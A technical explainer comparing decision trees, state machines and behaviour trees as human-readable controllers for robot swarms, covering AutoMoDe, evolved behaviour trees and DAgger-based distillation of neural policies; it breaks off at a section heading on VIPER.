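# Human-readable controllers for multi-robot systems: decision trees and other alternatives to neural policies

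## Robot controllers that people can read

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that share a task, such as moving goods through a warehouse or searching a field. Each robot runs a controller, the rule it uses to turn its observations into its next action. Researchers who train robots mostly call a controller a "policy". A neural policy is a trained neural network, in effect a long list of numbers. A readable controller is one whose own text or diagram a person can follow from observation to action, such as a branching series of yes/no tests.

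In an invented example, 20 small wheeled robots carry items from a depot to a nest. The floor is black at the depot, white in the nest and grey everywhere else. Each robot has three readings: whether it is carrying an item, the colour of the floor beneath it, and the number of neighbours (other robots within about half a metre). Its controller uses these readings to choose one of five actions: search, pick up, go to the nest, drop, or move away from a crowd. All 20 robots run the same controller.

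### One robot's partial view

A single computer that collects the readings of all 20 robots and directs them together needs fast and reliable communication, and the number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, as Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. With five actions each, 20 robots have about 95 trillion joint actions at every step. Designers therefore usually let each robot act on what it can observe.

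The standard formal model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every robot picks an action using only its local information. The world then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and all the robots' actions. Each robot receives its own new observation, and the team receives one shared reward. In general, a robot's controller is a function from its whole history of observations and actions to its next action. A reactive controller uses only the latest observation. Amato warns that reactive controllers can be arbitrarily worse than those that use history, but there are far fewer of them to search through. If the carrying robots observe their neighbour count only as "more than three" or "three or fewer", they have 12 possible observations and about 244 million possible reactive controllers. For a task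 only three actions long, there are about 10^110 possible controllers that use the full observation history.

The other robots add another difficulty. A robot on grey floor with two neighbours cannot predict its next reading, because that reading depends on what the neighbours do, and they act on readings that it does not have. If the other robots follow fixed rules, the robot at least faces a stable problem in which their histories are part of the hidden state. If the whole team is learning, the problem changes as they learn. Early in training, most robots wander and the depot is quiet. Once they have learned to fetch items, the depot is crowded, and whatever a robot learned about the quiet depot is out of date. This is called nonstationarity. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it with partial observability and the need to learn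 coordinated behaviour as the challenges that distinguish teams from single learners.

### How a neural policy gets its weights

A small network for the carrying task might take five input numbers (one for carrying, three for the floor colour, one for the neighbour count), pass them through 32 intermediate units and return a probability for each of the five actions. It has 357 adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

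Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and reward. The robots act, usually in a simulator, and the team earns a reward of, say, 1 for each item that reaches the nest. REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, then applies the following update after each action *a* that a robot took at history *h*:

ψ ← ψ + α γ^t G ∇ log π(a | h)

Here ψ is the network's weights and π(a | h) is the probability the network gave to the action. The gradient ∇ is the direction to shift the weights to make that action more likely. G is the total reward that followed, α sets the size of the shift, and the factor γ^t gives less weight to later steps. Actions that came before many deliveries therefore become more probable. Most commonly, the training algorithm may use information from the whole team, while each finished controller runs on its own robot's observations.

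Evolutionary methods need no gradient. The computer generates many networks with different weights, scores each by the items its team delivers in simulation, keeps the best, changes their weights at random and repeats. Some methods also evolve the wiring of the network. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) keeps the wiring fixed to avoid a larger search and heavy additional computation. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, describe such automatic methods as turning the design of a swarm (a large, self-organised group of robots) into an optimisation problem, in which an engineer specifies the task and a search finds the control software. If the search runs in a simulator, the controller can do worse on real robots because of the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the real world.

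Both procedures score a network only by its reward, so no single weight has to correspond to an idea such as "crowded". Reordering the 32 intermediate units gives a different list of weights with exactly the same behaviour. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, describe the resulting policies as often hard to inspect, which matters most where someone has to verify them or be accountable for them. With 0 to 19 neighbours, a robot in the toy team has only 120 possible observations, so an engineer could run the network on every one and print a complete table of its choices. This is impractical for camera images, which have far too many possible values, and for networks with internal memory, whose output also depends on all earlier observations.

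### One controller in three readable forms

Designers usually build readable controllers from modules, which are ready-made behaviours or conditions. *Understandable Controller Extraction from Video Observations of Swarms* (2022) uses nine, including "move in the direction of neighbouring robots" and "move in a random direction". The carrying team's five actions are also modules. For instance, GO TO NEST steers towards a lamp above the nest, and the controller determines only when it runs.

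A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests on observations that ends in an action. Its depth, which is three here, is the largest number of tests on any path.

```
carrying?
├─ yes: floor white?
│       ├─ yes: DROP
│       └─ no:  GO TO NEST
└─ no:  floor black?
        ├─ yes: PICK UP
        └─ no:  more than 3 neighbours?
                ├─ yes: SPREAD OUT
                └─ no:  SEARCH
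```

A finite-state machine is a set of behaviours, one active at a time, with conditions for switching between them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a set of inputs, an initial state, and a function that gives the next state for each pair of state and input. An output function specifies what the machine does. In the version below, each state is a behaviour and the robot starts in SEARCH. It switches at most once per step, and if two lines apply, it follows the upper one.

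```
SEARCH      → PICK UP      if floor black
            → SPREAD OUT   if more than 3 neighbours
SPREAD OUT  → PICK UP      if floor black
            → SEARCH       if 3 neighbours or fewer
PICK UP     → GO TO NEST   if carrying
GO TO NEST  → DROP         if floor white
DROP        → SEARCH       if not carrying
```

A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions that is re-checked at every control step to select the action to run. Behaviour trees came to robotics from computer games.

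```
Fallback
├─ Sequence
│   ├─ carrying?
│   └─ Fallback
│       ├─ Sequence: floor white?, DROP
│       └─ GO TO NEST
├─ Sequence: floor black?, PICK UP
├─ Sequence: more than 3 neighbours?, SPREAD OUT
└─ SEARCH
```

At each step, a signal called the tick starts at the top of the behavior tree. Every node that receives it returns success, failure or running. A Sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A Fallback also ticks its children in order, but stops at the first that succeeds or is still running, so its children are alternatives in order of preference. In *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, Ögren and Sprague (2022) define each subtree as a pair (u, r), where u(x) is the control action and r(x) is the returned status in state x. In a Fallback of two subtrees, the action is u₂(x) if r₁(x) is failure and u₁(x) otherwise.

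The table follows one robot through five steps, spaced far enough apart for its readings to change.

| Step | Carrying | Floor | Neighbours | Answers in the decision tree | Switch in the state machine | Conditions that fail in the behaviour tree | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | grey | 5 | no, no, yes | SEARCH → SPREAD OUT | carrying, black | SPREAD OUT |
| 2 | no | grey | 2 | no, no, no | SPREAD OUT → SEARCH | carrying, black, more than 3 | SEARCH |
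| 3 | no | black | 1 | no, yes | SEARCH → PICK UP | carrying | PICK UP |
| 4 | yes | black | 1 | yes, no | PICK UP → GO TO NEST | white | GO TO NEST |
| 5 | yes | white | 4 | yes, yes | GO TO NEST → DROP | none | DROP |

On this uneventful trip the three forms agree. Small disturbances separate them.

Suppose the item slips from the gripper between steps 4 and 5. The decision tree and the behaviour tree test "carrying?" at the next step and send the robot searching. The state machine has no line for this event, so it drives the robot to the nest without the item, switches to DROP there, and only then returns to SEARCH. One extra line would fix this, but the diagram doesn't show that it is missing. Five states allow 20 possible switches and the machine above has seven, so a reader checking for gaps must consider the other 13. Gammelli and colleagues accordingly recommend state machines for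 structured settings in which a designer can foresee every relevant situation. They call the machines brittle in other settings and cite the flight software PX4, whose diagram is already complex with relatively few states.

The state machine best illustrates the use of memory. When the neighbour count hovers between three and four, the decision tree alternates between SEARCH and SPREAD OUT, because it always maps the same readings to the same action. In the state machine, a designer can prevent this by changing one condition, so that a robot leaves SPREAD OUT only when it has one neighbour or none. A robot with two neighbours then continues whichever of the two actions it was already doing. However, a reader can no longer tell the action from the readings alone and must also know the robot's current state.

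The behaviour tree shows priorities by position, with higher branches coming first. If the robots are given a battery gauge, a single branch at the top, "battery low?, GO TO CHARGER", covers every situation, whereas the state machine needs a new switch out of each of its five states. The status an action returns also lets the tree move on when the action fails. If another robot has taken the last item from the depot, PICK UP returns failure and the tick passes to SEARCH, but the decision tree keeps selecting PICK UP as long as the floor is black. A person can also see an action's purpose from the nodes above it. In a larger tree by Ögren and Sprague, "move to object" is under "make sure robot near object", which is under "make sure object in gripper", which is under "make sure object at goal".

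Constant re-checking can also cause errors, and these are harder to spot by reading the tree because each line looks reasonable by itself. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to fetch a cube and place it at a delivery point. If the tree checks "robot at delivery?" before "cube in hand?", the robot drives to the delivery point and then sets off for the cube. As soon as it moves, the first condition fails and the robot turns back, repeating this endlessly. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that follows a path of waypoints and counts a waypoint as reached only while it is close by. When it leaves the first waypoint for the second, the first no longer counts as reached, so the robot turns back. The usual fix is a Sequence that stores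 which children have already succeeded, but this reintroduces the hidden memory of a state machine.

Neither behaviour trees nor state machines are always smaller, so size does not settle the choice either. In the 2024 comparison, a behaviour tree that a planner generates for M actions has about 7M − 1 graphical elements. A fault-tolerant state machine has about 5M + 4, plus M − 1 for each state that needs switches to all the others. For five actions, the behaviour tree has about 34 elements and the state machine 29, but the state machine becomes larger once two states need the full set of switches. State machines and behaviour trees with stored variables can produce the same robot behaviours, and behaviour trees also generalise decision trees. Iovino and colleagues ran a state machine and a behaviour tree on the same mobile manipulation task and found that the robot behaved the same with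 both, though the behaviour tree became the easier of the two to maintain as the task grew more complex.

### Three things called "interpretable"

Papers use the word "interpretable" in at least three senses. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) distinguishes policies that are understandable in themselves, understandable copies of an opaque policy, and explanations produced after training that don't make the policy itself more readable.

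The three forms of the carrying controller belong to the first kind if they stay small. *SPOT* (2025) points out that a person can follow a size-limited tree by hand and understand each test separately. The form alone does not guarantee either of these. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) prints part of a policy for a video game with a ball and an opponent, in which six nested tests on coordinates, with thresholds such as 1.24 and −0.41, lead to the action "LEFT". The paper describes such policies as fully transparent about each low-level choice but still difficult for humans to interpret because of their size. Ringer and Tokic include compactness in the requirement, so the policy must be short enough to read and simulate.

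A readable copy usually comes from distillation, which means training a simpler controller (the student) to copy a trained one (the teacher). Fidelity is the share of test situations in which student and teacher choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) distils each neural policy in a team into its own decision tree. At a depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 tests. A person can trace one decision through at most 15 tests, but nobody will take in the whole tree. Saulières counts 34 works that learn a copy and 54 that learn an understandable policy directly. Among the works that use decision trees, 17 learn a copy and 10 learn the policy directly.

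Explaining a neural network's choices after the fact does not change the network. A typical method computes how strongly each input influenced a choice. It might show that floor colour mattered most when a robot dropped its item, but an engineer still would not know what the robot would have done on a grey floor. *SPOT* warns that such explanations can be incomplete or misleading. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds the same weakness in saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image but make neither the inputs nor the decision rule transparent.

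A readable controller is guaranteed to match what the robot executes only if it actually runs on the robot. A copy of a neural network meets this condition if engineers remove the network and install the copy in its place. The robot may then perform worse where the copy disagrees with the network, but the text still matches what the robot executes. If the network stays on the robot, the copy is a description with an error rate. With 95% fidelity and 20 robots each choosing ten actions a second, the description would be wrong about ten times a second across the team, possibly in the rare situations that an investigator cares about. Even when the readable controller runs on the robot, the guarantee does not cover what happens inside its modules. The carrying controller shows when GO TO NEST runs but not how it steers, and a faulty floor sensor can make a readable rule fail.

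### What readable controllers are supposed to gain and lose

A common claim in this literature is that readable controllers help people analyse, repair and control robots. Iovino and colleagues want readable policies so that people can monitor and debug them, and so that workers near a robot can understand what it is going to do. Analysis can also mean model checking, in which an algorithm computes whether a formal model satisfies a stated property, or the probability that it does. One such property is that no robot ever drops an item outside the nest. An explicit rule with few branches is a convenient starting point for such a model.

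Much of the support for the claim that people can read these controllers comes from how the controllers look on the page. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns short programs for choosing among scheduling rules, argues that users can step through a few conditions and trace the branch that led to a choice. However, one of its conditions is a weighted sum of five quantities, and the paper leaves studies with human subjects to future work. Experiments with readers are needed to show whether people can follow a given controller. Understanding one robot's rule is also easier than predicting what the team will do, since collective behaviour, as Garzón Ramos and Hauert stress, emerges from the robots' interactions with one another and with their environment.

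The second claim is that readability reduces performance or adaptability. *Cognition to Control* (2026) compared a neural policy with a decision tree that had the same inputs and actions, in a simulated transport task with three carriers. The neural policy succeeded in 74.7% of trials on average and the tree in 70.3%, a modest gap of 4.4 points on one task. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of the observations with a threshold, and each leaf holds a formula instead of a plain action. An engineer can inspect the path to a decision, but the tests are less readable than "carrying?" or "floor white?". A tree with simpler tests might perform worse, or might match the neural policy on an easier task.

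Adaptability is harder to assess. Garzón Ramos and Hauert ask whether a swarm in the open world should follow static rules or keep learning. Readable controllers are usually treated as the static option, but a reactive neural policy whose weights stay fixed after training is also a static rule. A fair comparison has to separate the controller's form from whether anything, on the robot or off it, updates the controller once conditions change.

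## Assembling a controller from ready-made behaviours

An engineer could write the carrying team's rules by hand because the right order of actions is obvious. For most swarm missions it isn't, and the engineer has to guess a rule for one robot, watch what 20 copies of it do together, change the rule and try again. Automatic modular design automates this trial and error. An engineer first writes a set of modules for one type of robot, and can reuse them for many missions. For each mission, someone defines a score that a computer can calculate from a simulated run. An optimiser then selects modules, connects them, tunes their settings and scores each attempt in the simulator. The engineer loads the best controller onto every robot.

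*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced a family of methods that assemble controllers from ready-made behaviours. A main motive was the reality gap between simulation and real robots. A neural network can represent so many behaviours that training may fit it to quirks of the simulator, which is less likely with a controller limited to ready-made modules. Readability was a by-product of the format, since the optimiser outputs a small state machine with named parts.

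### Chocolate's twelve modules

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) presents Chocolate, a method for designing controllers for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot. The robot's sensors detect nearby obstacles, light and the colour of the floor (black, grey or white), and a communication board counts and locates other e-pucks within 70 cm. The controller sets the wheel speeds ten times a second. Chocolate builds every controller from six behaviours and six conditions. The table follows the definitions in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues, 2020).

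| Module | Effect | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | drives straight; at an obstacle, turns on the spot for a random number of steps | longest turn, 0 to 100 steps |
| Stop | stands still | none |
| Phototaxis | drives towards the light | none |
| Anti-phototaxis | drives away from the light | none |
| Attraction | drives towards neighbours | strength, 1 to 5 |
| Repulsion | drives away from neighbours | strength, 1 to 5 |
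| Black floor | true with probability β on black floor | β |
| Grey floor | true with probability β on grey floor | β |
| White floor | true with probability β on white floor | β |
| Neighbour count | more likely to be true with more neighbours | midpoint ξ, 0 to 10; steepness η, 0 to 20 |
| Inverted neighbour count | more likely to be true with fewer neighbours | as above |
| Fixed probability | true with probability β, whatever the readings | β |

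The neighbour-count condition is true with probability 1/(1 + e^(η(ξ − n))), where n is the number of neighbours. With ξ = 4 and η = 2, the probability is 12% for three neighbours and 88% for five.

The optimiser arranges these modules in a probabilistic finite-state machine, with one condition on each switch between states. If several conditions are true at once, the robot picks one of those switches at random. A machine has at most four states, with at most four switches out of each. The same module may appear several times with different settings.

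Francesca and colleagues print a two-state example to explain the notation that they gave to human designers. It is a good exercise in reading such a machine:

```
ATTRACTION  → STOP        if black floor (β = 1)
STOP        → ATTRACTION  if grey floor (β = 1)
            → ATTRACTION  with probability 0.25
```

The robots drive towards one another. On a black patch, each robot stands still about four-fifths of the time and creeps towards its neighbours for the rest. It checks its conditions every tenth of a second and has a 25% chance of leaving STOP at each check, so the average halt lasts four steps, or 0.4 seconds. The robot then drives for one step, detects that the floor is still black and halts again. Although the diagram uses only plain words, a reader who skips the arithmetic could wrongly conclude that the robots park when they reach a patch.

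### The score and the search

The optimiser receives only the score from each simulated run. In one of Chocolate's five test missions, 20 robots must gather in a white shelter open on only one side. The score adds up the number of robots inside at every step for 120 seconds, so early arrivals count for more. In another mission, the robots must form a connected network that covers as much floor as possible. This score is measured only at the end, so a controller is not penalised for letting the robots wander before then.

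A full machine of four states and 16 switches allows 6^20 choices of modules, about 3.7 million billion, not counting where the switches lead or how the parameters are set. Chocolate searches this space with an algorithm called Iterated F-race, which draws a set of random machines and runs them all in simulation from one starting arrangement after another. A Friedman test compares the machines by their rank on each start, so that one unusually easy start doesn't dominate the comparison. The algorithm removes any machine that does significantly worse than at least one other, which leaves more simulation runs for the rest. When the race ends, it draws new machines that resemble the survivors and races those, continuing until it has used its budget of 200,000 simulated runs. A search of that size takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster with 400 processor cores.

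An earlier method, AutoMoDe-Vanilla, used the same modules but ran only a single race among random machines. To test it, Francesca and colleagues asked five doctoral students to define one mission each, without telling them which design methods would be used on it. Each student then designed controllers for two of the other students' missions, writing unrestricted C++ for one and assembling Vanilla's modules within Vanilla's size limits for the other. They had four hours per mission and could test only in simulation. The researchers loaded all the controllers unchanged onto 20 real e-pucks and ran each one ten times.

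Across the five missions combined, the students who assembled modules beat Vanilla, so Vanilla's search had missed better machines that were possible within the same limits. Chocolate, which differs from Vanilla only in its search, beat both Vanilla and the students. Its lead over the students was clear in the shelter mission and in one where robots gather on a black circle, while in two others the results were about equal.

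The students also did better when restricted to small state machines built from the twelve modules than with unrestricted code, which surprised them. Francesca and colleagues attribute this to the reality gap, which reduced the performance of the unrestricted code more. All five students came from one laboratory, so the study does not show how Chocolate compares with swarm engineers in general. Vanilla also outperformed a neural method, which the later section on real robots discusses.

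### A state machine or a behaviour tree

Ligot and colleagues asked whether a behaviour tree would work better than the state machine used in Chocolate. Their method, AutoMoDe-Maple, replaces only the state machine and keeps the same robot, modules and optimiser, so any difference in performance comes from the form of the controller.

One of their two missions is foraging. Two black circles serve as food sources, a white area is the nest, and a lamp stands behind the nest. E-pucks cannot grip anything, so the score counts a pick-up when a robot enters a source and a delivery when it next enters the nest. Most of Chocolate's machines explored at random until they found a source and then steered by the lamp. Three of the ten machines in the first experiment did something cleverer and searched only the grey floor, leaving the nest at once whenever they entered it. A machine wired as follows,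 with every β equal to 1, would behave that way:

```
EXPLORATION      → PHOTOTAXIS       if black floor
                 → ANTI-PHOTOTAXIS  if white floor
PHOTOTAXIS       → ANTI-PHOTOTAXIS  if white floor
ANTI-PHOTOTAXIS  → EXPLORATION      if grey floor
```

A robot wanders over the grey floor until it crosses a food source. It then drives towards the lamp, which brings it to the nest, where it delivers the food. It drives away from the lamp until the floor is grey, then resumes its search. If it strays into the nest while searching, the second line sends it back out. None of the six conditions can test whether the robot is carrying food, but the active state indicates this, because a robot in PHOTOTAXIS is always carrying food.

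Chocolate's behaviours fit awkwardly into a behaviour tree. Exploration has no natural end, and the robot has no way to tell whether it has succeeded or failed, so the action can only ever return running. This removes much of what the returned status is for, such as moving on to an alternative when an action fails. Maple therefore pairs each action with a condition that ends it, and permits one shape of tree:

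```
Sequence with memory
├─ Fallback: black floor?, EXPLORATION
├─ Fallback: white floor?, PHOTOTAXIS
└─ Fallback: grey floor?, ANTI-PHOTOTAXIS
```

The robot explores while "black floor?" fails. Once the condition succeeds, the Sequence moves to the next pair without rechecking earlier ones, and after the last pair it returns to the first. Such a tree is a loop of up to four stages, one per pair, each with a single exit. The clever foraging machine needs two exits from EXPLORATION, one for black floor and one for white. In the tree above, only black floor ends exploration, so a robot that strays into the nest keeps looking for food there.

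With 50,000 simulated runs per design, Maple and Chocolate performed about equally well in both missions, in simulation and on 20 real e-pucks. Ligot and colleagues then varied the budget from 500 to 200,000 runs and compared the results in simulation. With 5,000 runs, Maple was significantly better at foraging, and Chocolate's state machines did no better than robots that only wander. With 200,000 runs, Chocolate was better because its state machines had the second exit. The pattern arises because Maple has only 6^8 (about 1.7 million) possible module choices, while Chocolate has 3.7 million billion, so Maple's space is quicker to search but contains fewer good controllers.

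In the other mission, aggregation, all 20 robots must gather on one of two black spots. Maple needed 1,000 runs to beat a trivial rule of exploring and stopping on black, and Chocolate needed 10,000. With larger budgets they performed equally well, but neither solved the mission. In the best median result, 13 robots were on the same spot. If each robot had picked a spot at random, the fuller one would have held about 12 on average, so the robots barely coordinated their choice.

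Of five looser tree shapes, each given a budget of 50,000 runs, none foraged better than Maple and only one did better at aggregation. Another of the five lets the tree negate a condition, which makes the clever foraging strategy possible again. If EXPLORATION ends on "not grey floor", a robot that strays into the nest moves on to PHOTOTAXIS, finds the floor already white and proceeds directly to ANTI-PHOTOTAXIS. But this works only if the grey-floor test has β = 1. At β = 0.95 the test fails by chance in one step out of 20, and a searching robot has a 40% chance of ending its search within any one second. Ligot and colleagues could build such a tree by hand, but the optimiser was unlikely to find the exact setting.

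They conclude that behaviour trees have an advantage over state machines here only when the simulation budget is small. This conclusion applies to behaviours that never finish. The result could differ for robots that can tell when an action has succeeded or failed.

### Evolving trees from smaller pieces

*Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics* (Jones, Studley and colleagues, 2018) searches for trees built from smaller behaviours, with fewer restrictions on how they are combined. The experiments used 25 kilobots, cheap robots that move by vibration. A projector marked out a round nest in the middle of the arena, surrounded by a 10 cm gap with a food region beyond it. The tree has three movements, each lasting half a second: turn left, turn right and go forward. Each returns success when it ends, so the tree can use Sequences and Fallbacks without Maple's restrictions. Conditions compare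 readings with numbers or with one another. Kilobots have no sense of direction, but by passing messages they can estimate whether they are getting closer to the food or the nest.

Jones and colleagues searched for controllers using genetic programming, which evolves programs. Each run began with 25 random trees and scored each one in ten simulations of 300 seconds. The three best passed unchanged into the next generation. The other places went to winners of small tournaments. Most of these winners then swapped random subtrees with one another (crossover) or had a node, a subtree or a number changed at random (mutation). Behaviour trees suit crossover because every subtree is a complete behaviour tree, so a swap always produces a tree that runs. The team completed 25 independent runs of 200 generations, about 1.1 million simulations in all.

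The score is the amount of food collected as a share of a theoretical maximum, in which every robot shuttles between nest and food by the shortest path. At the kilobots' speed of 8 mm per second, this maximum is 300 items. The best tree scored 0.104 at the end of evolution. It averaged 0.075, or about 22 items, in 200 fresh simulations and 0.058, or about 17 items, in 20 runs on real robots. The drop from fresh simulations to real robots is a reality gap, but the earlier drop probably reflects luck, since picking the highest of many ten-run averages favours trees that had easy starts. The best of the 25 evolutionary runs also finished far above the median, so a designer who runs evolution only once should expect a worse tree.

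Grammatical evolution gives the designer tighter control over which programs can arise. The designer writes a grammar, which is a list of rules for building programs. For instance, one rule may allow a Sequence to contain a condition followed by an action, and another may allow an action to be "explore" or "move away". The genome is a string of numbers, and whenever a rule has alternatives, the next number determines which one is used. Mutation and crossover change the numbers, but the grammar still maps them to well-formed programs.

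In *GEESE*, Neupane, Goodrich and Mercer (2018) used this method to evolve foraging rules that outperformed a hand-coded solution. Each agent in their simulations carries one genome, collects copies of the genomes of agents it meets, and breeds a replacement once it has enough, so there is no central population. In *Learning Swarm Behaviors using Grammatical Evolution and Behavior Trees*, Neupane and Goodrich switched from state machines to behaviour trees and at first gave the grammar 28 very small behaviours. Useful combinations rarely evolved, so they merged behaviours that obviously belonged together, such as "go to", "towards" and "move", and reduced the set to 21.

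*Efficiently Evolving Swarm Behaviors Using Grammatical Evolution with PPA-Style Behavior Trees* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2022) then gave every action the same fixed structure. A Fallback node checks whether the action's goal already holds, and if it doesn't, the tree checks the preconditions and acts. This structure also provides a score that doesn't have to be redesigned for each mission. An agent gains a point when a goal condition holds or the whole tree succeeds, and loses two when it violates a constraint. Agents earn further credit for varied programs and for visiting new places. In the test, 100 agents on a 100 × 100 grid had to either bring food home or clear debris from the nest. A run succeeded if the agents moved more than 80% of the items within 12,000 steps. The new method succeeded in 75% of 64 runs and its predecessor in 9.3%.

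This success depends on continuous evolution. When Neupane and Goodrich froze the evolved programs and copied the best ones to a new group, the agents brought home less than 1% of the food. Foraging requires at least four subtasks (finding the site, picking up, returning and dropping), and 97.8% of the 3,235 evolved programs contained only one. The swarm forages because agents keep replacing their programs as they meet. Each program is short enough to read, but none describes how food gets home, and an agent may be running a different one a few steps later. Trying out programs this way on a physical robot could also cause a crash. *Resilient swarm behaviors via online evolution and behavior fusion* (Neupane and Goodrich, 2024) addresses the dependence on continuous evolution by combining several behaviours in one program, with conditions that activate or suppress each of them. It reports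 that fixed groups of such agents can cope with disturbances.

### Dead branches

Evolution can keep anything that does not lower the score, so evolved trees pick up parts that do nothing. The best kilobot tree had 24 nodes. Two of its tests used a memory slot that the tree never writes to, which is therefore always zero. Another asked whether a reading was at least as large as itself. Several Sequences sat inside other Sequences without any effect. Jones and colleagues simplified the tree by hand to 18 nodes:

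```
Fallback
├─ Sequence: not in food?, FORWARD
├─ Sequence: LEFT, food no closer?, FORWARD, LEFT,
│            FORWARD, food no closer?, FORWARD, FORWARD
└─ Sequence: LEFT, nest 59 mm closer? (5 times), LEFT
```

A lone robot drives forward until it reaches food, turns and moves until it is out of the food, and then drives forward, probably into the nest. The last line still contains an action, the final LEFT, that should never run. It requires the robot to come 59 mm closer to the nest in one control step, and a kilobot moves only about 4 mm. But the robot estimates its distance from its neighbours' messages and falls back to a default of 500 mm when none arrive, so regaining contact might produce such a jump. Checking whether a branch is dead can therefore require knowing how the sensors behave as well as reading the controller.

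Pruning a tree by hand can also change its behaviour. The evolved tree checks whether food is getting closer three times in its second line, and the simplified tree only twice. According to the published definitions, the missing check runs one control step after an identical one. The reading may have changed by then, so the two trees may sometimes act differently. The scores above belong to the evolved tree. Anyone who prunes a controller should therefore run both versions on the same readings and compare their actions. Jones and colleagues propose software that would automatically remove unreachable and ineffective branches.

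A size penalty is of limited help against dead branches. The kilobot score falls only when a tree takes up more than three-quarters of the available memory, and the 24-node tree was far below that. The designer can instead forbid the tree shapes that cause dead branches. One of the looser versions of Maple allows an action in place of the condition. Since the action never finishes, the robot performs it until the end of the run and everything after it is dead. The optimiser often produced such trees for foraging, with EXPLORATION in that position. Maple's standard shape rules them out. A grammar can also introduce dead branches. The 2022 grammar allows a dummy goal condition that is always true, and an action with only this goal never runs.

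### What the designer has to decide

Large modules make the search easier and the controller shorter, but they hide more of what the robot does. In a Chocolate state machine, moving towards light appears only as the word "phototaxis". The kilobot tree shows every turn, so the reader has to work out that a row of turns and forward steps means "leave the food". Neupane and Goodrich's 28 behaviours were too fine-grained for their search, while Chocolate's twelve modules were coarse enough for a person to assemble a good controller in four hours.

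The limit on controller size has to suit the simulation budget. In foraging, Maple's one-exit loop worked better with 5,000 runs, while the limit of four switches per state worked better with 200,000. A tighter limit also helps keep controllers readable, since the optimiser won't favour short ones unless the score rewards brevity or the format enforces it.

More simulation cannot make up for a missing module. If the carrying team has no DROP action and an item counts only when a robot has put it down in the nest, the four remaining actions and 12 possible observations allow 4^12, or about 17 million, reactive controllers. All of them score zero, as do controllers with memory. Iterated F-race would find no significant differences between candidates, so it would discard none of them and use up its budget without showing what was missing.

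The e-puck's communication board can send messages, but Chocolate's model of the robot leaves this function out. A robot running a controller assembled by Chocolate therefore cannot tell the others where it has found food. The swarm can still forage, but it cannot complete a mission that requires robots to pass on information the others cannot sense.

A low score, such as 13 of 20 robots gathering on one spot, does not show whether the modules, the size limit or the search is at fault. The students outperformed Vanilla, so a practical test is to give a person the same modules and size limit. If the person builds a better controller, the search needs more simulation runs or a better algorithm. If several people try and fail, the designer should look for a missing module or relax the size limit before running more simulations.

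## Copying a trained neural team into decision trees

Distillation trains decision trees (the students) to copy a neural team that already works (the teacher). Unlike automatic modular design, which searches for a good arrangement of readable parts, it doesn't require anyone to write behaviours beforehand. The teacher can also label any situation with an action, as often as the training program needs, and many networks also estimate how good each alternative action would have been.

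### Why recordings of the teacher are not enough

The obvious method is to run the neural team in a simulator, record each observation with the network's action, and fit a tree to these records. The usual fitting algorithm, CART, tries every available test, keeps the one that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this within each of the two groups until the tree reaches its depth limit.

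A tree can fit the recording closely and still control a robot badly. Suppose the network always turns away when a wall is half a metre away, so the recording contains no robot touching a wall. If the tree turns too late just once, the robot ends up against the wall, where the tree has no examples to follow. It may choose "drive forward", and the robot stays stuck. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell saw this happen in a Mario game (*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, 2010). Their teacher, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copies got stuck against obstacles, and more recordings of the teacher did not help.

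If a student errs in a share ε of the situations its teacher encounters, its total errors over a run of T steps can grow with T²ε rather than Tε, because an error at any step can spoil all the steps after it. Ross and colleagues cite a prediction task in which each output depends on the previous one. With a 1% training error rate and 100 steps, the formula for that task gives about 29 errors on average, whereas Tε would be one.

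Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the teacher, record its situations and actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Run the student and record the situations it gets into.
3. Label each of these situations with the action the teacher would have chosen there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new student on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the student that does best in separate test runs.

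The training data now includes the situation where the robot is against the wall, labeled "turn". In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering rule on a human driver's laps. The kart kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from an error. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) likewise found that students matched the teacher in about a third as many steps when trained on their own experience instead of the teacher's.

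The correction has a drawback for small trees. Early students perform poorly and reach situations that neither the teacher nor the final student would ever meet. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) points out that examples from these situations still affect the structure of the tree. If a tree has only 15 tests, using several of them on these examples leaves too few for the situations it will meet. Letting the teacher choose some of the actions in early rounds partly solves this problem. In the Mario game, it raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on levels about 4,250 long.

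DAgger reduces the worst-case extra cost to roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run. u is small if the teacher could recover from the error within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one error can ruin the whole mission, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

### VIPER and the states that matter

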